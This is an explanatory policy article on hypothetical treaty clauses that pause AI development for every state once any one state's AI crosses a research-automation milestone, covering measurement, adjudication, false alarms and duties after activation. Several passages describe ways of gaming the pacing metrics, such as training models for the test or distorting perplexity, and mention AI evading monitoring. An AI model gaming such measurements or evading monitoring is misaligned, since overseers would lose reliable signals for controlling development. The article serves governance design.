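# Treaty clauses that bind every state when any one state crosses an AI research automation milestone

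## What a joint activation clause is and where the idea comes from

A joint activation clause is a treaty term under which certain duties take effect for every party at once when any one party's AI reaches an agreed level of automating AI research. No known treaty in force contains such a clause for AI, and the name is a description, not an established legal term. The clause addresses a fear raised in most discussions of slowing AI development, that a government that restrains its own laboratories while a rival's continue may permanently lose its position. If the duties start for everyone on the same day, no government has to restrain its laboratories before the others do.

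Two rival states, A and B, might sign a treaty that names one milestone, an AI system that can carry out a research project at a leading laboratory, from choosing the question to producing the finished result, without human intervention. A's best laboratory is about eight months ahead of B's and reaches the milestone first. A must report this, and a body that both states have appointed checks and confirms the report. From the day it is confirmed, both states must halt training runs above an agreed size and let inspectors into their largest data centres. These duties bind B even though its own AI is still about eight months short of the milestone, and they mean that A is never restrained alone, at least in law. If B's laboratory had reached the milestone first, the same duties would have begun for both states. The milestone and duties are placeholders, and a real treaty could choose quite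 different ones.

The *crossing* is the moment the laboratory reaches the milestone, whether or not anyone outside knows. The *declaration* is the formal statement by the state or an appointed body that the crossing has happened. *Activation* is when the dormant duties become binding, and *lifting* is when they later end or are relaxed. A is the *leader* here and B the *follower*. A's *lead* is the time B would need, at its present pace, to reach A's current position.

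### Four ways to time the same duties

The same duties could start in other ways, and the choice decides who carries them first.

| Design | When the duties begin | Whom they bind first | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | On a calendar day written into the treaty | All parties together | Both stop on the date, wherever their AI stands |
| Individual trigger | For each state, when it crosses the milestone itself | The leader | A stops in March, B around November |
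| Joint activation clause | For all states, when the first one crosses | All parties together | Both stop in March |
| Clause that waits for all | For all states, when the last one has crossed | All parties together | Both stop around November |

Three of these designs start the duties for every state on the same day but differ in who sets that day. With a fixed date, negotiators have to guess in advance, and the field moves too fast for them to guess well. According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, the length of task that AI systems can reliably finish alone has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, if the date is a year too late, the systems will already be able to manage tasks eight times as long when the duties begin. If it is too early, every state has to accept restrictions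 before there is much to restrain.

Under an individual trigger, A pauses from March to November while B continues, and by November A has lost its lead. A government that can foresee this has good reason not to sign. If the duties instead begin only when every party has crossed the milestone, A works for eight months past it, with AI doing its research, before anything binds it. Any party without a serious AI programme could also prevent the duties from ever taking effect by never crossing. Drafters could fix that problem by counting only named states, but the eight-month delay would remain.

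Under joint activation, the leader's progress determines when every state must stop. Much of the burden falls on the follower, which has to stop while it is still behind. Whether a follower would accept that depends a good deal on the size of the lead.

### AI research automation, and why duties might wait for it

AI research automation means AI systems writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next in AI research and development. Anthropic has published a figure for its own use of AI in each task. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025.

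Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

The figure for choosing what to try next needs more careful interpretation because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had made a mistake. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and had a separate copy of Claude judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Mythos Preview's step was judged better 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was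 already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

In the spring of 2026, automation was advancing very unevenly across different kinds of work. Anthropic might already have passed a milestone defined by the share of code that AI writes, but it had not yet reached one defined by research judgement. Apart from the difficulty of measuring the work, negotiators could make the clause activate much earlier or later just by choosing which kind of work counts.

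Governments may want duties to wait for a milestone partly because of money and rivalry. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to the AI story in the summer of 2026, and that a record third of American wealth was tied to those same shares. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government with these concerns is unlikely to accept limits that start immediately, but it might accept limits triggered by an event it half expects never to happen.

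The milestone may never be crossed. Anthropic describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI does most of the work while people still set the direction, or AI systems design and build their own successors, which it calls recursive self-improvement. If the trend stalls, no state will cross a milestone set near recursive self-improvement, and the parties will have paid for some monitoring and little else. A fixed date would have bound them anyway. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, but a treaty needs signatures from people who disagree about this. Those who think the milestone is twenty years away can sign without expecting to give up anything they would miss, while those who expect it next year get the protection they want.

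Delaying duties until a crossing could leave too little time to build verification, though. Anthropic points out that earlier verification regimes, such as the one for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, took decades to build, counting both the infrastructure and the trust. If a crossing comes within a year or two, duties that depend on inspectors could activate before there are any inspectors. Reporting and monitoring also have to run from the first day, since otherwise nobody outside the laboratory would learn of a crossing and the clause would never activate. The clause can postpone the restraint itself, which is the burdensome part.

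### From Anthropic's essay to "Pacing the Frontier"

Anthropic published the essay on June 4, 2026. Axios described the company as the first frontier laboratory, meaning one that builds the most capable models, to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic did not offer to stop immediately, but wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, and that it expected to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

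According to Anthropic, a meaningful pause requires well-resourced laboratories in several countries "agreeing to stop under the same conditions", with each able to verify that the others have stopped. It also has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

That comes close to listing the parts of a joint activation clause, but it leaves the central choice open. "The same conditions" could mean that one event stops everybody, or that an identical rule applies to each laboratory separately when it meets them, which would be an individual trigger. Anthropic remarked that a pause by one laboratory alone would merely change who the front-runner is. This favours the first reading, because an individual trigger restrains only the leader for as long as the lead lasts. The parties also differ, since Anthropic was writing about laboratories, whereas a treaty binds states, which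 must then find ways to bind their laboratories.

Some readers doubted Anthropic's motive. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, discusses the essay alongside reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing doesn't affect whether the conditions make sense, but it suggests how a proposal from the leading side can look to the other side. A treaty would have to work despite such suspicion.

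Seven weeks later, on July 28, employees of several AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it in full with 1,224 signatures. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they do not ask for a pause. They leave open whether the tools should ever be used to slow development.

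Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI's endorsement, which Mowshowitz quotes, is closer to the idea of a milestone than the statement itself. OpenAI wrote that at some future point frontier development may be accelerating so fast that the world will need to pace it, which is a condition rather than a date. OpenAI did not say how fast that would be, or whether one company's acceleration would be enough reason to slow everyone.

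The signatories disagree about almost everything a clause would have to settle, including whether to use the tools at all. Danny Sawyer of Google calls deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but The Decoder reports that he signed because a planned approach is better than a panicked one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, does not know whether or when slowing will be necessary but thinks it negligent to have no plan. His colleague Leo Gao writes that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, can imagine urgently wanting an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, in the near future.

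They also differ over who should write the rules. John Schulman, chief scientist at the company Thinking Machines, would prefer the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government steps in. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants democratic processes to decide the pace, starting with more domestic openness about what the companies are training and using internally. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, mentions antitrust law as one obstacle to a coordinated slowdown, which is a reason to involve governments early.

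An OpenAI employee who signs as viemccoy opposes stopping outright and promises to fight any pause made permanent by "endless unachievable gates". Someone with that worry would first read a treaty's terms for lifting the pause. Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI researcher, does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl.

These comments come from a small minority of the signatories. The GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the list, made on the day of publication (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, of whom 70 had left a public comment. What the other 94% would accept is unknown.

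Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, thought the statement far too mild. One of his complaints, in remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, is that human security measures are futile once recursive self-improvement starts in earnest. If he is right, a clause that activates at full automation would come too late, and drafters would have to set the milestone well below the level they fear.

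By September some companies had begun to act, but only individually. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei warned in his announcement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. The same month, a group of American state legislators urged all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing scheme immediately, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). Such a scheme could bind companies to one another, but it would not bind any state.

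### What governments have agreed

The two governments that matter most here are those of the United States and China. Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to the statement includes a suggestion that these two would be enough to begin with. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI.

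At their Washington summit in September, China and the US agreed to use their AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the working-level steps were important.

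Of all these steps, the channel comes closest to providing a component of a joint activation clause. If the two governments ever agreed to notify each other of a crossing, they could send the notice through it. But nobody outside the two governments can yet tell what would count as an incident or what notice each side would owe the other, as Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A notice also wouldn't require the receiving state to do anything.

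The United States and China don't even use the same term for the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side, and where the White House wrote "SI Dialogue" and "SI incidents", the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" both times. The difference is harmless in a press release, but a treaty with a milestone would need a single definition, much more precise than either term.

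In a speech in New York before the next summit, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), another report of the speech, adds that the dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development.

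Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and reached an understanding on military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders accept that a person must take part in any decision to start a major military operation. This limit on how armed forces use AI applies at all times, has no trigger, and does not restrict the research that produces the next model. Bessent said explicitly that it had nothing to do with competition, and he argued in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the military understanding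 would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The two governments have a place to talk, an emergency line and a shared principle about weapons, but no agreed milestone, no body to declare that one has been crossed, and no restraint on AI research, whether already in force or waiting to be triggered. Analysts who spoke to ABC News after the September summit thought substantial cooperation unlikely soon. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

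Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists the unfinished business for that meeting as import-duty cuts and the fate of a tariff truce.

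## How one state's crossing becomes a duty for all

State B's duties do not begin automatically when state A's laboratory reaches the milestone. Someone has to measure what A's AI can do, hand over the evidence and declare a crossing. The other parties need a chance to object, a body has to decide, and every government then has to order its laboratories to stop. The most detailed model for such a procedure is in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They designed it for AI companies.

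### When one company's test result stops the others

The scheme has five steps. First, evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop a biological weapon. Second, if a model is found to have such an ability, it "fails", and its developer stops training and deploying it. Third, other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. Fourth, the first developer, often with outside help, finds out why the model failed and adds safeguards. Fifth, work resumes once a safety threshold is met. The third step makes this a joint trigger, because a company whose own models have passed every test has to pause when a rival's model fails.

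Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who acts.

| Version | Who tests | How other developers learn of a failure | Who polices the pause | Who lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside testers or both | From published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | From the developer | The other developers, using contractual penalties | The developers together |
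| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | From the auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | From the regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

They prefer any of the other options to voluntary pausing. They think the mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable, and that the law should eventually require pauses. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey statement didn't mention whether laboratories should also pause when the dangerous model is somebody else's.

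Alaga and Schuett's scheme includes no measure of which models are "similar", so a company could reply that its model has a different architecture and carry on. A joint activation clause avoids that argument because its duties fall on every party, whatever its AI looks like. The scheme also doesn't specify where the danger threshold should lie. The threshold has to be high because a pause is so intrusive, but if it is too high, it will let dangerous models through.

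The mutual auditor scheme works best with only one auditor. Auditing is profitable, so other firms will want the business, and a laboratory may well prefer the least demanding one. Alaga and Schuett allow for several auditors, with a pause starting if any of them reports a failure, but they concede that it would be difficult to agree on one danger threshold across different tests. A company can also break its contract and pay the penalty, so they suggest large penalties tied to revenue. They acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits.

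In 2023 they thought the worry that Chinese companies would catch up during an American pause was overblown, partly because they saw little incentive for Chinese companies to build frontier models. Amodei's warning about Chinese companies in September 2026 suggests that this reason is much weaker now. A scheme that binds only American companies leaves in place the fear that China will catch up, which joint activation is meant to remove.

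American competition law may also forbid the stronger versions. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without weighing its benefits. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a coordinated pause has that form. Voluntary pausing carries little legal risk because nobody has agreed to anything, but it achieves little for the same reason. A contract among developers carries the most legal risk. If each developer instead signed a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still cut another's output. The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause work would also prove in court that an agreement exists.

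Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. A society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead grants that a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and would fall on many bystanders. A company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, which federal regulators cannot stop.

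His cleanest solution is a statute, though he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. A company that stops because the law requires it is not conspiring with its competitors. This is a reason to use a clause between states, provided that each government writes the duties into domestic law before any crossing. The antitrust problem would return if a government relied on its companies to arrange the pause among themselves.

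### A treaty with safety institutes as judges

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and sets out a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which governments would enforce. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, set a threshold for the computing power used in training, and any model above it needs audits. Public evaluators with access to the model's inner workings test it at intervals during development. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the states must make sure that the model's development is paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield, Martin and Barten think it needs both the United States and China.

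The pause applies only to the model that the institutes found too risky. If that model belongs to state A, only A has to stop, so in practice the treaty contains an individual trigger. One added sentence could turn it into a joint activation clause by requiring every state to pause all development above the computing threshold whenever the institutes reject any model.

That sentence would make much more depend on the institutes' judgement. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get the security clearance it needs only for models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. B would then have to rely on A's institute to report whether A had crossed the milestone, and stop if it had. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, only five organisations that did similar work between them. The proposed terms also set no deadline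 for a decision and provide no appeal. These omissions would be much more serious if a decision stopped every laboratory in every member state rather than a single model.

### Measuring research automation

The institutes would judge risk in general, but a joint activation clause needs a test for one particular ability. The most developed attempt at a definition comes from Holden Karnofsky's work on *if-then commitments*, which are promises to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model has a certain capability, called a *tripwire*, and to delay development if necessary. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes a tripwire for AI research that a model can cross in either of two ways. The model can do all the tasks of the main research teams at a top AI company, or their equivalent, at a similar total cost, or it can lead, by any mechanism, to dramatically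 faster AI progress than in 2022–2024.

For the first condition, evaluators can give the model tasks from researchers' everyday work. Some of the most important tasks take months and need a lot of computing power. Karnofsky therefore suggests specifying a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision, and designing smaller tests around it that take less time and computing power. If a model does badly on a smaller test, it would almost certainly fail the limit eval too, and evaluators can stop there. They can conclude very little from a good score. The smaller tests are therefore useful while AI is far from the milestone but much less so as it gets close, when the parties most need an answer.

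The second condition avoids testing individual tasks, but evaluators can mistake other kinds of progress for automation. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the research group's index of AI capabilities began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Evaluators who looked only at the speed of progress might have declared a crossing because of a new training method.

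The companies' figures from 2026 disagree just as much. If the milestone were "AI does half the work", Anthropic would have passed it by May 2026, judged by its share of AI-written code. OpenAI counted research tasks instead. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that its agents had completed 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI would have been just short of the milestone overall, well past it for monitoring training runs (79%) and far short of it for writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

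Whether Google DeepMind had crossed a milestone would have depended on whether evaluators looked at how much work AI did or how much it sped up progress. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. An inspector would have had trouble reconciling that finding with an interview the next month, reported by The News International, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

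METR, an independent evaluator, publishes a single number that anyone can follow over time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's November 2026 report found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder ones. Testers can check the answers to these tasks, but much of research is deciding which question is worth a month of computing time. According to the report's title, the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

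Any of these numbers might also change once a treaty depended on it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's research is done by AI, as well as human oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. Anthropic expects the figures to shift if laboratories coordinate to slow down. Even developers who hide nothing could train models specifically for the test. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping the test questions and some of the methods secret, and using long tests that involve people at several stages.

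### Perplexity as a simpler yardstick

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that doesn't require anyone to define research. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it gave probability pᵢ to the piece that actually came next at position i, its average *loss* over N pieces is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

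and its *perplexity* is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

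He also published OpenAI's own figures, although he remarks that they show competitors where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A METR employee quoted in the same piece doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing, but thinks it is much better than computing power alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. This objection to relying on computing power also applies to the computing threshold in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

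Pachocki named four difficulties with limiting perplexity. Laboratories' figures are hard to compare, they don't correspond to any test that people would act on, they miss progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily with a shared set of texts. They worry more about gaming. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite even if the model is extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but might have to read the training code and data to find a subtler one. Pachocki didn't say who the adjudicator would be.

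Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, had an overall capability score of 142.5 on Anthropic's measure, against 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

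Kaplan also thinks a developer could, with almost no effort, make its loss look worse without weakening the model. His third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models pick up unintended behaviour.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), tried to measure how much a perplexity limit would miss. Among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of those models (range 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading laboratories' private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

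The most serious problem with using perplexity to trigger a joint activation clause comes from Larsen and colleagues, who find it plausible that existing pretrained models could already become superhuman AI researchers with further training of other kinds. A laboratory could then cross the milestone without any change in its models' perplexity. They still favour a perplexity limit as one part of a larger system. Kaplan would add measures of overall capability after training, of the ability to evade monitoring and of how much AI speeds up AI research, which is close to the milestone itself. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants to track how much of the work of developing new models AI does. Perplexity could reasonably be used to select models for closer examination, while tests of actual research work would determine whether the milestone had been crossed.

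### From a test result to a binding duty

Suppose A and B have solved the measurement problem well enough to sign a treaty, and have appointed a joint body of experts. The deadlines below are invented and fairly short by diplomatic standards.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Evaluators at A's laboratory | A full test every three months | The test is too easy, or the evaluators miss what the model can do |
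| Evidence | The laboratory and A's government | 14 days | A withholds material it considers secret |
| Declaration | A's government, or the joint body if A stays silent | 3 days | Nobody declares |
| Challenge | Any party | 30 days | A party objects to gain time |
| Decision | The joint body | 14 days | The experts deadlock |
| Activation | Every government | 3 days | A government lacks the legal power to stop its laboratories |

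A test result can mislead in either direction. In an earlier primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Karnofsky notes that a model may do much better with different prompts, extra training or more tools, or may do well only because it has memorised similar tasks. He doubts that anyone will ever be able to completely rule out a tripwire capability in a model. He therefore recommends a buffer, with the duties starting when tests suggest that the capability is near. Under a joint activation clause, B would then have to stop because A is close to the milestone, and B may find that harder to accept than stopping after a confirmed crossing.

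The evidence has to concern the right model. Alaga and Schuett point out that, according to OpenAI's own documentation, the version of GPT-4 that outside auditors tested differed from the one the company released, and they suggest comparing digital fingerprints of the two. Outside evaluators also need access. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If evaluators like these reported to the joint body, most of the 14 days would be unnecessary. States may be less willing to allow this. In the survey of 51 experts, scrutiny of one laboratory by another was among the least popular proposals, and here the other laboratory's government would take part in the scrutiny too.

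The joint body needs the power to declare a crossing itself. If A alone could declare one, the clause would depend on the honesty of a state with a good reason to keep quiet. A state might also declare a crossing falsely to stop its rivals.

Much depends in a challenge on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement that would apply directly here. Luca Righetti wants tests convincing enough to persuade policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to show that their models are safe. Activation would be rare and late if B had to prove that A had crossed the milestone. Requiring A to prove that it hadn't would lead to early and possibly mistaken activation, because nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability. A workable compromise might be to shift the burden to A once its model passes an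 agreed test.

The joint body then has to reach a decision. Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement sends disputes to an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts. If A and B each appointed half the panel and a finding needed a majority, either side's appointees could block it by voting together. An odd number of members, with the last chosen by the others, would make a deadlock less likely, though two rival powers may not agree to let one outsider cast the deciding vote.

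Activation could take just days, but only if each government already has the legal power to stop its laboratories. A government that still needs a new law might take months, and the others would be restrained while they waited. A state outside the treaty could also be close behind the leader. Karnofsky suggests that some company commitments could include an "escape clause" allowing a developer to stop complying if someone who has made no such promise is about to build a more capable model. A treaty might need something similar, but this would give every party another way to avoid its obligations.

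### False alarms and delays

Because one state's crossing binds every party, a single false finding of a crossing can bind them all. Suppose that each assessment of a laboratory below the milestone wrongly finds a crossing with probability e, and that errors are independent. The chance of at least one false activation in n assessments is then 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. If five laboratories are assessed every three months, n is 10 after half a year and 40 after two years.

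| Error rate per assessment | After 10 assessments | After 40 assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 87% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% |

If one state's crossing binds every member, an assessor who is right 95% of the time would probably shut down AI development in all of them by mistake within two years, assuming forty assessments in that period. If each state were bound only by its own crossing, a state whose laboratories accounted for twenty of those assessments would face a 64% chance of being wrongly bound, but the mistake would not bind its rivals.

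Real errors would not be fully independent. If every laboratory took the same flawed test, errors would tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one false activation would be lower than the table suggests. Repeating the test would also be less likely to expose the mistake. Error rates would probably rise as laboratories approached the milestone, since a system just short of it is the hardest to judge. False alarms waste work, and Alaga and Schuett worry that people who have heard several may ignore a justified one.

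More careful checking takes time. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 1.8-fold during a three-month dispute. Even the 64 days from test result to activation in the timetable above allow 1.5-fold growth. If A crossed the day after a quarterly test, the next test would be about three months away. With the 64 days added, time horizons would be about 2.7 times as long by the time A and B had to stop. These figures assume that A keeps to the existing trend, but a laboratory whose AI has just learned to do its research may well go faster.

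### Reducing one risk without raising the other

Independent confirmation is the most familiar remedy. The table assumes that each assessor wrongly finds a crossing 5% of the time, misses a real one 20% of the time, and errs independently of the others.

| Rule for finding a crossing | False finding per assessment | At least one false activation in 40 | Real crossing missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 5% | 87% | 20% |
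| Two assessors, both must agree | 0.25% | 10% | 36% |
| Three assessors, two must agree | 0.7% | 25% | 10% |

Requiring two assessors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than a third of real crossings, which then go unnoticed until at least the next test. Requiring agreement from two out of three assessors produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed crossings than relying on a single assessor. This improvement depends on the assessors using different tests, and three outside teams would need access to some of the world's most closely guarded laboratories. If the teams worked one after another, the delay would also grow.

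With provisional activation, the duties begin at the declaration and lapse after, say, 60 days unless the joint body confirms the crossing. A then gains no research time by prolonging the dispute. At a 5% error rate, forty assessments produce two false alarms on average, or about 120 days of needless restraint over two years if each lasts the full term. That is a heavy burden, but the parties know the limit in advance. Provisional duties should also be ones that a state can undo, such as pausing a training run, and should not include letting inspectors into a data centre, because a government can't take back what they saw. Provisional activation also makes false declarations more tempting, because a declaration stops a rival for two months even if the experts later reject it.

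A two-stage trigger starts with lighter duties. Crossing a lower threshold would require more frequent tests, resident evaluators and any missing domestic laws, and only crossing the milestone itself would stop research. Perplexity or time horizons might be good enough measures for the lower threshold, because a false alarm there would waste some inspectors' time but not stop research. The two thresholds have to be far enough apart to give the parties time to prepare. If the first were set at half the time horizon expected at the milestone, they would have 3.6 months at the present rate of doubling. At a quarter, they would have a little over seven months, which is still not long to install inspectors in another country's laboratories. Drafters who choose this design would do better to set the first threshold low enough that the leading laboratories have already passed it when the treaty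 takes effect.

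## What every party must do after activation, and how it ends

When the joint body confirms that A has crossed the milestone, B's government must also give its laboratories orders, even though none of them has built anything comparable. Depending on the treaty, those orders could range from sending in a few more reports to stopping all training. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, works out several of the options in detail. It is written for a US government regulating its own companies, but recommends broadly similar measures for an international agreement.

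| Duty | What laboratories in every state must do | What it means for B, eight months short of the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Report large training runs and what their best models can do | Costs little, but shows A how far behind B is |
| Outside auditors | Give auditors about the same access as employees | B admits inspectors because of a model it doesn't have |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Use, say, 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | B keeps 5% for improving its models, out of a total that may be much smaller than A's |
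| Bar on recent models | Use only models at least nine months old for AI research | B works with weaker tools than A |
| Full pause | Stop improving models altogether | B stops where it is |

### From extra reports to a full pause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes notification as a step towards a much stricter treaty. The US and China would regularly disclose what their most consequential AI systems can do, and announce major training runs in advance. Reporting would not slow any party's AI development. Some reporting has to start when the treaty takes effect, so activation would only extend it to more models and require more detail.

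Auditors make the heavier duties enforceable. The AI Futures Project wants them to work like privileged employees so they can check what a company's chips are doing. A government can appoint auditors for its own companies fairly easily, but the US and China would have to agree on them.

Requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for certain uses would slow research without shutting the companies down. Each company would use at least 70% to run models for outside customers, which keeps revenue coming in, and at least 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, so the company would have to publish the code and results of nearly everything it did with the 25%. If it used that share to improve its models, its competitors would get the results of work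 it had paid for. The required safety share would start at around 5% and rise once the rules worked. Companies that had to publish too much might keep their best code out of the safety experiments, which would then reveal less about the models that matter.

Companies could also try to get research done through their customers. A customer could generate training data with the company's model and sell it to the company, or the company could train on records of what its customers did. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices.

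Equal percentages keep states with less computing power at a disadvantage. If A had ten times as much computing power as B, A's 5% would equal half of B's total. B's companies might also have too few customers to use up 70%, and would then have to leave chips idle. In return, B could read A's published safety research.

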